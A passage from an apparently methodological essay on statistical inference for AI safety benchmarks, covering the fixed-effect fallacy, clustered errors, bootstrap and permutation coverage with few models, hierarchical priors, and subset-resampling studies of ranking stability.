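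Forty items are far too few for claims about single models, however. A model with a 20% unsafe rate would have a margin of error of ±12 points. In a paired comparison of two named models like A and B, the minimum detectable difference would be about 16 points, compared with 6 points for 300 items. A model that gave no unsafe responses could still have an unsafe rate as high as 7%. Such scores are precise enough for the group comparison only because the errors average out across many models. A researcher who wants both kinds of result could run all 300 items on the few models discussed by name and a random 40 on the rest.

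The formula also leaves out σ²_gap, which only adding items can reduce. If the gap varied across items with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best number of items for this budget would rise to roughly 75. The formula also assumes that more models of each kind are available. This is realistic for smaller models, many of which have open weights, but a study may include every available frontier model and still have budget left.

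### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this kind of mistake for more than fifty years, but their samples are of words, while safety researchers' are of models. Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment by Coleman that the psychologist Clark used in 1973. Suppose people do a task, such as spelling, equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter draws random lists of nouns and verbs, tests people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another draws different lists and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

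Both results may be correct for the words on the lists. But the experimenters can't extend them to all nouns and verbs, because they sampled the words and then calculated their standard errors as if no other words could have been chosen. Recruiting more people would only make each experimenter more confident in the wrong conclusion. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Here, a fixed effect is one that stays the same across the population of interest, and a random effect is one that varies.

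Judd and colleagues cite a review of one field of psychology in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets for them to judge. Safety panels have the opposite imbalance, with many items and few models, so the fallacy is more likely to concern the models.

Suppose the frontier and smaller models in the invented panel come from populations with the same average unsafe rate. Chance in the selection of models would still produce gaps between the groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The pooled analysis calls any gap above 2.9 points significant, so it would report a difference in about 66% of studies instead of the intended 5%. If two laboratories each tested their own ten models, they would reach significant and opposite conclusions about one time in five. With 3,000 items, the false-positive rate would rise to about 89%, because adding items shrinks the pooled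 margin but doesn't reduce the variation from model selection. Even if models varied by only 5 points, the rate with 300 items would be about 41%.

These rates are consistent with simulations of the original problem. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words and found that tests allowing for only one of the two sources of variation could, in extreme cases, have error rates at least ten times the nominal rate. The factor in the invented panel is 13. Forster and Dickinson also found that tests allowing for both sources become very conservative when one of them varies little, so researchers who use these tests may miss real differences.

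*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) still described the problem as pervasive and largely ignored almost forty years after Clark. For instance, experimenters showed participants photographs of particular Black and white people and drew conclusions about the two categories without allowing for the choice of photographs. The paper recommends mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli together. Software for fitting mixed models can also treat both AI models and test items as random.

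### Are the models a sample?

The fallacy arises only if the tested models are meant to represent other models, which is disputed. The margin of error is ±15 points if they are and ±2.9 points if they are not.

The argument for treating the panel as fixed is that frontier models, unlike nouns, are few enough that someone can list all those available in a given month and test them. A company choosing a model, or a regulator asking what the public can use now, wants to know about those systems. On this view the models are not a random sample, so only the items and responses contribute to the standard error. The margin of ±2.9 is then too wide, because pooling ignores the fact that the models answered the same items. If the correlation between any two models' scores were 0.5, as in the paired example, the margin would be about ±2.0.

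Abadie and colleagues make the general version of this argument in the 2022 revision of their paper. Economists often have data from every cluster they care about, such as all the U.S. states, and a calculation that assumes those clusters are a few draws from an endless supply then overstates the uncertainty. They reject the common view that clustering standard errors is a harmless precaution. In one of their simulations, where the data covered all 52 clusters and a randomly assigned treatment varied within each, the true standard error was 1.95 on their scale. The ordinary formula gave 1.97 on average, and the clustered formula gave 56.4. They also reject the view that similar outcomes within a cluster are enough reason to cluster. By that reasoning, a high intraclass correlation doesn't by itself justify treating a fixed panel of models as a sample.

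The case for treating the panel as a sample depends on what researchers claim. "Frontier models are safer than smaller ones" is a claim about a category, and readers will apply it to models the study left out, later versions of tested models and systems that do not exist yet. Researchers who meant only the ten systems they tested could have listed them. Judd and colleagues use a similar criterion for their experiments, treating a factor as random if the conclusion should also hold for other participants or targets the researcher might have used. Some papers avoid the problem by claiming less. *AMEL* reports a consistent pattern across its 12 models but does not extrapolate to untested model families.

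There are cases in between. In the formula of Abadie and colleagues, the variance from sampling clusters is multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the share of the population's clusters in the data. If the five frontier models were half of all frontier models, and the five smaller models a tiny share of all smaller ones, the standard error of the group gap would fall from 6.5 to 5.7 points. If the five were all the frontier models, it would fall to 4.7. Even then the margin would be about ±13 points, because the five smaller models still have to represent a large and varied population. The fixed reading therefore needs a complete list of both groups, which is much harder to draw up for the smaller models.

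Testing every model would also not be enough for a causal claim, because it would show how the two groups behave but not whether being a frontier model causes the difference. Abadie and colleagues give a separate reason to cluster standard errors in causal comparisons. When every unit in a cluster gets the same treatment, the result depends partly on which clusters happened to get it, even if the data cover the entire population. Their example uses census records of 2.6 million people in the 50 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. They compared earnings in places where at least 55% of residents had some college education with earnings elsewhere. The standard error was 0.0012 when they treated people as independent and 0.0312, or 26 times as large, when they clustered by state.

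The frontier label works the same way, since all 300 responses from a model share it. For a causal claim, the model is therefore the smallest unit that can count as an observation. If the label mostly follows the developer, the unit may have to be the developer. Abadie and colleagues' improved standard errors do not help here, because they need treated and untreated observations within the same cluster, and no model is both frontier and smaller.

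Clustering also does not make a comparison of frontier and smaller models fair, because models are not randomly assigned to the two groups. Frontier models may also be newer, come from richer companies and have had more safety training, and the gap between the groups includes the effects of all these differences. Judd and colleagues warn that non-random assignment generally biases an estimated effect, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

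Critics of the sampled reading make a more basic objection: panels are never random samples. Researchers test the models that are popular, affordable or easy to reach. No one knows what population these models came from or how likely each was to be included, so a standard error for "models in general" seems meaningless. The population also changes, since next year's frontier models will be trained differently and may differ from this year's in ways that no current panel can show.

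The objection is correct, but it also applies to items, because the "super-population" that Miller assumes for them is hypothetical too. Anyone who accepts a standard error for items despite this needs another reason to reject one for models. One possible reason is that prompts are easier to imagine as interchangeable, since a researcher can write another 300 in the same style but cannot produce another five frontier models.

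The objection undermines the general claim, not just its wide interval. If ten hand-picked models cannot represent a population, the conclusion applies only to those ten, and the ±2.9-point margin doesn't measure uncertainty about the population either. If they can represent it to some extent, the ±15-point margin shows how much the gap would vary under random selection, and biased selection adds an error of unknown size. The ±15-point margin can also be too narrow, because σ²_model is calculated from the panel, and a panel of similar, well-known models will vary less than the full range of models.

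## Simulations: which intervals hold with few models or few items

The margins calculated so far, from ±4.2 points for a pair of models to ±15 points for the group gap, are all meant to give 95% coverage. They rely on approximations that improve as samples grow, so coverage in small studies may fall short of 95%. Researchers check this by simulation. They choose a true value, simulate thousands of data sets from it, calculate an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the true value.

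### Few items

The 1.96 standard errors used in a 95% interval come from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works for small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, the coverage expected from using 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. Coverage was lower with fewer questions.

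Ordinary bootstrap intervals failed in a similar way, even with 10,000 resamples each. If a model answers every question correctly, every resample contains only correct answers, so the interval has zero width no matter how many resamples are drawn.

Two other methods came close to their stated coverage at every size. The Wilson interval contains the true rates under which the observed share would be unsurprising. It uses the standard error implied by each candidate rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed share is 0% or 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the true rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior and u unsafe responses among n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + u, 1 + n − u), and the interval is its middle 95%.

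| Unsafe responses | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −4.8% to 44.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% |
| 60 of 300 | 15.5% to 24.5% | 15.9% to 24.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The Bayesian limits are within one percentage point of Wilson's in all four cases. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

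The uniform prior gave the Bayesian method an advantage, since the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies concentrated in a narrower range, for example around 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for very small data sets, but the excess width shrank quickly with more questions.

The 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies, including those near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval is at its worst. For a true unsafe rate of 20%, direct calculation gives coverage of 94.6% with 30 items, 93.3% with 100 and just under 95% with 300, compared with 89% in the earlier ten-item example. Coverage goes up and down as the number of items grows because the number of unsafe responses must be a whole number. The normal interval is therefore good enough for most of the models in the invented panel.

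The 95% Wald interval is much less reliable when unsafe responses are rare. With 300 items and a true rate of 1%, it covers the true rate only about 80% of the time, because a model that gives zero or one unsafe responses gets an interval that ends below 1%. At a true rate of 0.9%, coverage is 93%. With the same number of items, the Wilson interval covers a 1% rate about 97% of the time. The Wald interval's normal approximation depends on the number of unsafe responses as well as the number of items, so a safety study with several hundred items can still have a small-sample problem.

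This also helps explain why simulations of the bootstrap seem to disagree. The job-search company Indeed simulated a system with 70% accuracy in 2,000 trials per setting and got bootstrap coverage of 95.2%, 96.0% and 95.2% with 100, 200 and 400 inputs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a much wider range of scores, including cases where most were zero, and drew small samples from real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all of these settings, and Arawjo advises against them below 100 items. An accuracy of 70% is an easy case for the bootstrap, whereas safety data with few unsafe responses are more like Arawjo's cases where most scores were zero.

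Miller defends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new ones. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They decline to name a minimum safe size, because that depends on the data, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large samples. So the two sides agree from about a thousand items upward. At 300 items and a 20% unsafe rate, the intervals from the two approaches differ by less than half a percentage point at either end. The disagreement matters for benchmarks of 100 items or fewer, and for larger ones on which models rarely fail.

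### Paired models and clustered items

Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models answering the same questions. They drew both true accuracies at random and made the models' answers correlated, usually positively. With few questions, the intervals from all the non-Bayesian methods they tried had coverage well below the stated level. Their Bayesian method, which estimates the correlation along with the two accuracies, did better.

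Arawjo later tested a simple alternative, the Bonett-Price interval. It adds one to each of the two counts of items on which only one model fails, adds two to the number of items, and applies a normal-approximation formula. Its worst-case coverage and false-positive rate were better than the Bayesian method's, and it ran much faster. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. The simulations behind the recommendation covered 15 to 100 items, so they don't directly show which method is better at 300.

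For models A and B in the invented panel, choosing between the ordinary paired interval and the Bonett-Price interval makes no practical difference. With 33 items on which only A fails and 9 on which only B does, the ordinary interval runs from 3.8 to 12.2 points and the Bonett-Price interval from 3.7 to 12.2. But suppose one model gives five unsafe responses on 300 items and the other gives none. The ordinary interval then runs from 0.2 to 3.1 points, which suggests a real difference, while the Bonett-Price interval runs from just below zero to 3.4 points. The Bonett-Price result is consistent with the exact McNemar test, which gives a p-value of 0.063 for the same counts.

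Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, using tests made up of several tasks that each had a separate true accuracy. Normal intervals had too little coverage on small data sets, even with Miller's clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian model that included the task structure reached the stated coverage at all sizes.

This was a severe test because the simulated intraclass correlation within a task averages about 0.6, compared with the 0.1 assumed earlier for safety templates. The test also favored the Bayesian method, which assumed the same kind of task structure that had generated the data. But milder cases have the same problem, because the precision of a clustered standard error depends on the number of clusters. If the 300 items came from 12 equally sized templates, the interval with the normal cutoff would have about 91% coverage. A cutoff suited to 12 clusters would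 restore the intended coverage, but would raise the minimum detectable difference between A and B from 11 to about 12 points.

### Few clusters

When a conclusion is about frontier and smaller models in general, each model is a cluster, and the invented panel has only ten. Economists also have few clusters when they compare a handful of states or regions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) simulated this problem in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, using 5 to 30 clusters of 30 observations each. (This is not the Miller who wrote about language models.) They generated 1,000 data sets per setting and tested a true hypothesis, so a valid 5% test would have rejected it about 5% of the time.

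| Method | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ignore the clusters | 43% to 50% |
| Model the clustering correctly, but use the 1.96 cutoff | Roughly 14% with 5 clusters, 9% with 10, 7% with 20, 6% with 30 |
| Redraw whole clusters and recompute a t-statistic each time | About 8% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Not distinguishable from 5% |

The second row shows the rates that a t-distribution implies, and Cameron and colleagues report that their simulated rates were similar. Extreme values are more likely in a t-distribution than in a normal distribution, because it allows for the standard error being an estimate. They become more likely still as the number of clusters falls.

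Cameron and colleagues also varied the cluster size from 2 to 100 observations, with ten clusters. Larger clusters raised the false-positive rate of the method that ignored clustering but made no significant difference to the other methods. So if an interval is too narrow because a panel has few models, adding items would not fix it.

Another simulation used real wages by state and year, with invented policies that had no effect. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan had earlier run a bootstrap on such data and reported false-positive rates of 44% with 6 states, 23% with 10 and 13% with 20. Cameron and colleagues got considerably lower rates from the same method and could not explain the difference. Both groups used a version of the bootstrap that ignores clustering when it calculates the standard error within each redraw, which defeats part of the method's purpose.

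Redrawing can also make an interval too wide. With six states, an interval based on the spread of the redraws gave false positives only 0.1% of the time. Many redraws contained only one state with the policy or only one without it, and their nonsensical results distorted the calculation. A researcher with ten models can mostly avoid this by redrawing the frontier models and the smaller models separately, so that each redraw has five of each.

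### Why redrawing five models gives too narrow an interval

If a researcher redraws five frontier and five smaller models from the invented panel 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the group gaps as the interval, that interval will be too narrow.

Part of the problem is that a small panel allows few distinct resamples. Drawing five times with replacement from five models can produce only 126 different sets, ignoring order, so 10,000 resamples repeat the same sets many times. On average, a resample includes 3.4 of the original models, some of them more than once. A resample's mean can't be higher than the most unsafe model's score or lower than the safest model's.

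The redraws also vary too little. A bootstrap treats the five tested models as the whole population and measures their spread around their own mean. Five models lie closer to their own mean than to the population's true mean. The usual formula for a standard deviation corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five. The bootstrap doesn't, so its standard error shrinks by a factor of √(4/5), from 6.5 to 5.8 points.

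Finally, the middle 95% of the redraws extends about 1.96 of these reduced standard errors to either side. That multiplier does not account for the uncertainty in estimating how much models vary, so a t-distribution's cutoff is used to include it. The cutoff depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent deviations that go into the estimate. With ten models and two group means, there are eight degrees of freedom, which gives the cutoff of 2.31 used earlier.

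The shrunken standard error would reduce the t-interval's margin from ±15 points to ±13.4, and also using the 1.96 cutoff would reduce it to ±11.4. If true rates are roughly normally distributed within each group, the expected coverage is as follows.

| Models per group | Redrawing models | Full standard error × 1.96 | t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 88% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 91% | 95% |
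| 10 | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| 20 | 94% | 94% | 95% |

With five models per group, the bootstrap would produce a false group difference in about 12% of studies. That is far below the pooled analysis's 66% but still more than twice the stated error rate. Field and Welsh (2007), cited in Indeed, also found that resampling clusters underestimates the variance when there are few clusters.

A common refinement, the bias-corrected and accelerated interval, adjusts the limits for bias and skew. It did not help in either set of simulations, so neither bias nor skew is the cause of the problem here. Cameron and colleagues found that it gave false positives about as often as ordinary clustered standard errors, and Indeed found no measurable change for plain accuracy.

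Cameron and colleagues report one contrary result. Redrawing ten clusters gave close to 5% false positives when the variable of interest was the same for every observation in a cluster, as the frontier label is for a model. They could not explain why. The result may not apply to the frontier label, which takes only two values, because their variable took a different value in each cluster.

### What to redraw

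The choice of what to redraw also decides which question the interval answers.

| What the researcher redraws | 95% margin for the group gap | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Items | About ±2 | The items, with these ten models |
| Models, within each group | ±11.4 | The models, with these 300 items |
| Both | Between ±11.5 and ±12 | The models and the items |

The first margin again assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' scores. It suits the fixed reading of the panel and is reliable with 300 items. Redrawing models includes some variation from items, because each model's observed rate already contains chance variation from its own 300 responses. But only redrawing the items captures the possibility that the items as a whole favour one group, which is the σ²_gap term in the variance of the group gap.

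Redrawing both models and items covers all of these sources and, as Owen showed, somewhat overstates the variance. In this panel, the overstatement adds less than half a point to the margin. That is too little to offset the shrinkage from having only five models per group, so the margin is still about 3 points narrower than the t-interval's. With 100 models per group, redrawing both would be a sound choice.

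Studies with several responses per item involve a similar decision about what to redraw. Indeed compared ways of redrawing 200 items with five responses each. Redrawing items and keeping each item's five responses together gave 95.2% coverage. Redrawing items and then redrawing responses within each item gave 98.9%, with intervals about 30% wider. The second step counts the randomness of the responses twice, because that randomness already contributes to the differences between item averages.

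Taking a majority vote over the five responses and then redrawing the inputs gave 0% coverage. A majority vote is more accurate than a single response, so the intervals estimated the vote's accuracy instead of a single response's. In a safety study, the vote can understate how often a model responds unsafely. If a model has a 20% chance of an unsafe response on every item, the majority of three responses is unsafe on only about 10% of items.

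### Methods that allow for few models

The simplest remedy is to run an ordinary two-group t-test on the ten models' unsafe rates rather than on the 3,000 responses. This gives the ±15-point margin and assumes that true rates are roughly normally distributed and vary equally in both groups. If frontier models varied by 5 points and smaller ones by 15, Welch's t-test, which allows unequal spreads, would have about five degrees of freedom and a margin of about ±18.5 points.

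Bowyer and colleagues also tried t-intervals and judged them useless, because with very few questions the intervals were wider than the range from 0 to 1. They were applying the intervals to single right-or-wrong answers. Each rate here is an average of 300 responses, which suits the method much better, and the width of the intervals here reflects real uncertainty about how much models vary.

Researchers who use regression software will more often see cluster-robust standard errors. For equal groups of five models, the basic formula shrinks the standard error by the same factor of √(4/5) as the bootstrap. With ten clusters, Stata multiplies the variance by about 10/9 and uses a cutoff from a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom. In the invented panel, these adjustments give a margin of ±13.8 points and about 93% coverage. Cameron and colleagues also tested a stronger correction, which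 is equivalent to recomputing the result with each cluster left out in turn. With ten clusters and a cutoff based on eight degrees of freedom, its false-positive rate was not distinguishable from 5%. Its margin for the invented panel would be about ±15.9 points, slightly wider than necessary.

Equal cluster sizes help these methods. When half the clusters had 10 observations and half had 50, the uncorrected standard errors gave many more false positives. A panel in which every model answers every item has equal clusters, but the advantage disappears if a researcher groups the models by developer and one developer supplied half of them.

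The wild cluster bootstrap avoids redrawing models altogether. For the group gap it works like this:

1. Assume there is no gap, and record how far each model's rate lies from the mean of all ten.
2. For each model, toss a coin. On heads keep its deviation, and on tails reverse the sign, so that a model 8 points above the mean becomes one 8 points below it.
3. Recompute the gap and divide it by its clustered standard error to get a t-statistic.
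4. Repeat many times, and find the share of these t-statistics that are at least as large in size as the real one. That share is the p-value.

The method keeps all ten models in every repetition, so no group is missing or reduced to copies of one model. It also compares t-statistics instead of gaps and re-estimates the standard error in each repetition, so the comparison accounts for uncertainty about the spread. In the wage simulations, its false-positive rate was about 5% even with six states. Ten models allow 1,024 patterns of signs, enough for p-values as low as 0.002.

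A permutation test needs even fewer assumptions. If the frontier label had nothing to do with safety, any five of the ten models would be equally likely to have it. The researcher calculates the gap for each of the 252 ways to choose five models from ten, and the p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one in either direction. The real split always counts, and so does the same split with the labels exchanged, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The test gives this value whenever every smaller model has a higher unsafe rate than every frontier model, whether the gap between the groups is 1 point or 40.

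With five models per group, there are 252 ways to split the models, and the p-value is below 0.05 only if the real gap is among the 12 largest. With four per group there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. With three per group there are 20 splits and the smallest is 0.10, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level, however many items the models answered. The permutation test does not assume normally distributed rates, but it does assume that the models would be interchangeable if the groups did not differ. If one group varies much more than the other, that assumption is false even when the means are equal.

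### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model estimates each model's unsafe rate, the mean of each group and the spread between models together. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses one to compare two classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, over several data sets. The hierarchical model gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent and the probability that they really differ. Analysing all the data sets together also produced less estimation error than taking each one's average separately. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical models to AI evaluations.

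Hierarchical models reduce error by pulling extreme results toward the group mean, and noisier results move further. In the invented panel, suppose a model has an observed unsafe rate of 35% and its group has a mean of 20%. The model's estimated rate would be about 34% with 300 items but about 31% with 40, because with fewer items more of its distance from the mean is probably chance. Hierarchical models are therefore most useful for estimating individual models' rates when there are many models and few items for each.

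The prior on the spread between models can considerably change the result for the group gap, because the data provide only eight degrees of freedom for estimating that spread. The following margins assume an observed gap of 10 points and an observed spread of 10 points in each group. An "informative" prior carries as much information about the spread as the panel does.

| Prior on the spread between models | 95% margin | Probability that frontier models are safer on average |
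|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | ±14.9 | 92% |
| Informative, centred on 5 points | ±11.0 | 96% |
| Informative, centred on 10 points | ±13.7 | 93% |
| Informative, centred on 20 points | ±21.4 | 83% |

With a nearly flat prior, the interval is the same as the t-interval. The informative priors give margins that differ by a factor of almost two on the same data. With 50 models per group, the same priors would change the margin by no more than about 10%. Adding items wouldn't reduce the priors' influence in this way, because items provide little information about how much models differ.

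Critics of Bayesian methods object that such a prior can be arbitrary, and Bowyer and colleagues avoid this problem by using broad, uninformative priors for accuracy. A very broad prior is harder to defend for the spread among ten models because it leaves out useful knowledge, but a narrow one may determine the result. If the prior is based on earlier panels with similar items, readers can check its justification. If no such panels exist, a researcher can report the margin under several priors, which shows whether the conclusion depends on the prior, for example by holding only when models vary by 5 points.

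## Studies that resample existing results: rankings and correlations

Unlike in a simulation, nobody knows a real model's true unsafe rate, so researchers use the results of many models on a large benchmark as a partial substitute. They keep a random subset of the items or the models and check whether it gives the same ranking or correlation as the full results. They repeat this many times for each subset size.

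Studies that resample existing results often compare two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that the rankings order differently. If two rankings of ten models order three of the 45 pairs differently, τ is 0.87.

### Subsets overlap with the full results

The full results are also a sample, since the benchmark could have included other items. Agreement between a subset and the full results therefore shows how much the results change when a researcher uses fewer of these items, but not directly how close the full ranking is to the one that unlimited similar items would give.

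In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models on 899 difficult questions from 261 fields. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of the questions at each of three sizes and compared the top ten models' ranking on each subset with their ranking on all 899 questions. In what they call a preliminary run, the mean τ was 0.89 with half the questions, 0.93 with 70% and 0.97 with 90%.

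This rise comes largely from overlap, since a 90% subset contains nearly the same questions as the full set. If σ² is the variance of one question's score, the difference between the average over n questions drawn from a pool of N and the pool's average has a variance of σ²(1/n − 1/N). The standard deviation of that difference is a third as large for a 90% subset as for a half subset. If disagreement between the rankings (1 − τ) shrinks in the same proportion, a τ of 0.89 for half the questions implies about 0.93 for 70% and 0.96 for 90%, close to the reported values.

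Subsets with half the items are more informative, because when n is half of N, the formula gives σ²/N, which is also the variance of the full score around the score on unlimited items. The 0.89 is therefore a reasonable guess at how well the ranking on all 899 questions matches the ranking on unlimited similar questions. At that level of agreement, about two or three of the 45 pairs would be in the wrong order.

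*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of prediction methods for data tables, estimates this agreement in another way. Its 108 tables correspond to items here and its prediction methods to models. Rankings from two separate halves of the tables had a mean τ of 0.86. From how agreement grew with the number of tables, the paper estimates a τ of 0.93 between the full ranking and the ranking on unlimited tables. The formula above gives the same figure, because the rankings from two separate halves differ from each other by twice as much as the full ranking differs from the ranking on unlimited tables.

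It also helps to compare the subset's ranking of models with a ranking based on items outside the subset. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probability judgements are coherent, has a short version drawn from a longer one. *JevBench* notes that agreement between the two is not an independent check because they share items, so it also ranks 21 models on the 10,800 tests found only in the longer version. The rank correlation with the short version was 0.983, the same as for the full longer version.

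Other shortened benchmarks look less stable when researchers redraw their items. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept about 35% of the items in 15 benchmarks, choosing those that scored best on its measures of quality. The shortened benchmarks' ranking of 14 models had a mean τ of 0.93 with the full ranking, but this agreement was more likely because the items were chosen using results from 11 of those models. Rankings from repeated redraws of the items had a mean τ of only 0.69 with one another.

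### How large a gap keeps two models in order

A single τ for a whole ranking does not show which pairs of models are in the right order. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined pairs of models. They used existing results from 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on three other benchmarks, and drew subsets of 10 to 1,000 items. For each subset size, they found the smallest difference in full-benchmark score at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

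Two models had to differ by 20 points on MMLU for ten random items to order them reliably. With several hundred items, a gap of about 2 points was enough. More elaborate ways of choosing items helped mainly with very small subsets. The best of them at that size, Anchor Points, groups items on which earlier models behaved alike and keeps one item from each group. Ten items chosen this way could order models 3 points apart on MMLU and 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. With about 250 items or more, random subsets were competitive with the other methods, and with 1,000 items Anchor Points was the worst method. The elaborate methods also need results from earlier models on the full benchmark (300 models in most of the experiments), which a new safety benchmark would not have.

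Yauney and colleagues also compared the subsets with a half of each benchmark that they had set aside. The necessary gap hardly changed when they selected items from a whole benchmark, but rose modestly when they selected items separately for each subject or task.

Putting two models in the right order takes a smaller true gap than establishing that they differ. A gap of 0.84 standard errors gives the right order 80% of the time, while the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors. For models A and B in the invented panel, these are 1.8 and 6.0 points. The 2-point figure is therefore not the smallest difference that a few hundred items can establish. A researcher who has to choose one of two models can reasonably act on the observed order, but a published claim that one is safer needs the larger gap.

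A whole ranking is much less stable when the models' scores are close together. With ten items chosen by Anchor Points, two models had to differ by about 6 points to be ordered reliably on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, where the models' scores covered a narrower range. Yauney and colleagues also examined 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, most with accuracies between 27% and 40%. About half of the pairs differed by 5 points or less, too little for a subset of 25 items to order them reliably. Even with 1,000 items, the ordering was unreliable for the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

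Suppose for simplicity that the two groups in the invented panel have the same mean and that any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The expected agreement with the true ranking is then as follows.

| Items | τ if models vary by 10 points | τ if models vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With 300 items, two or three of the 45 pairs of models would be in the wrong order if the models' scores vary by 10 points, and four or five if they vary by 5.

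All of these are capability benchmarks, apart from *STRABLE*, which ranks other prediction methods. Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, split a safety benchmark into subsets this way. Larsen's study of refusals redrew responses to each prompt, which tests the stability of the prompt's label rather than the ranking of models. A closer case is *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), which compared six models on HarmBench and redrew the results 1,000 times. It counted how often a pair of models changed order between differently worded instructions to the AI judge. The safest and least safe models kept their places, with reversals in at most 1% of redraws, and most reversals were among the four models in between. But these reversals combine the effects of the items and the judge's instructions, so they do not show how many items a safety ranking needs.

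The numbers from capability tests should apply roughly to safety tests with unsafe rates near 20%. A single response has a variance of 0.16 at that rate, compared with 0.25 at an accuracy of 50%, so the same number of items gives slightly more precise results. The numbers do not apply to tests that most models almost never fail, because many pairs of models would tie.

### Items from few sources

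Random subsets also fail to represent a benchmark whose items come from a few templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the design effect predicts the loss of precision in this case. The first test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. One small model attempted every problem 64 times. The simulated evaluations each used 100 problems and 16 of the attempts at each, with the same mix of difficulty levels, but varied in how many templates the problems came from.

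| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because their formula uses the number of problems but not the number of templates. Differences between templates made up about three quarters of the variance between problems, so a second variant of a template added little information. The cluster bootstrap, which resampled whole templates, did better but still fell short with ten templates, for the same reason it does with few models.

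Qiu then checked whether pilot data could have predicted the larger spread. Data on 15 of the original questions gave an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.74. For ten problems per template, the usual design effect formula gives a predicted standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, times as large as with 100 separate templates. The measured ratio on problems from the other 85 questions was 3.52.

The usual formula was too low because it assumes an endless supply of templates. The comparison design drew 100 of only 210 available templates, so its scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. Qiu's full formula allows for this. For one difficulty level, it is:

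Variance = (1 − t/T) × σ²_b/t + (1 − V/N) × σ²_w/(tV) + σ²_a/(tV)

The evaluation uses t of the T available templates and V of the N problems from each. σ²_b is the variance between templates, σ²_w is the variance between problems from the same template, and σ²_a is the variance from randomness in the model's attempts. This formula predicted a ratio of 3.49, the median over 20 ways of dividing the questions between the pilot and the test. Single predictions were off by −13% to +16%.

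The corrections 1 − t/T and 1 − V/N suit a claim about one particular benchmark, which is a finite set of prompts, just as the factor 1 − q suits a claim about a finite set of models when the panel includes a share q of them. They would understate the uncertainty of a claim about prompts in general. Qiu leaves them out when widening intervals after an evaluation.

A second test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository were only slightly alike, with a ρ of about 0.037, but drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The 40 tasks therefore gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. The cluster bootstrap interval contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository it never did, because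 every redraw contains the same 40 tasks and the interval has no width.

Intervals based on outside data had much better coverage. Qiu multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), taking ρ from the pilot. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% for the clustered designs on GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten.

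Qiu turns these results into a procedure for planning an evaluation:

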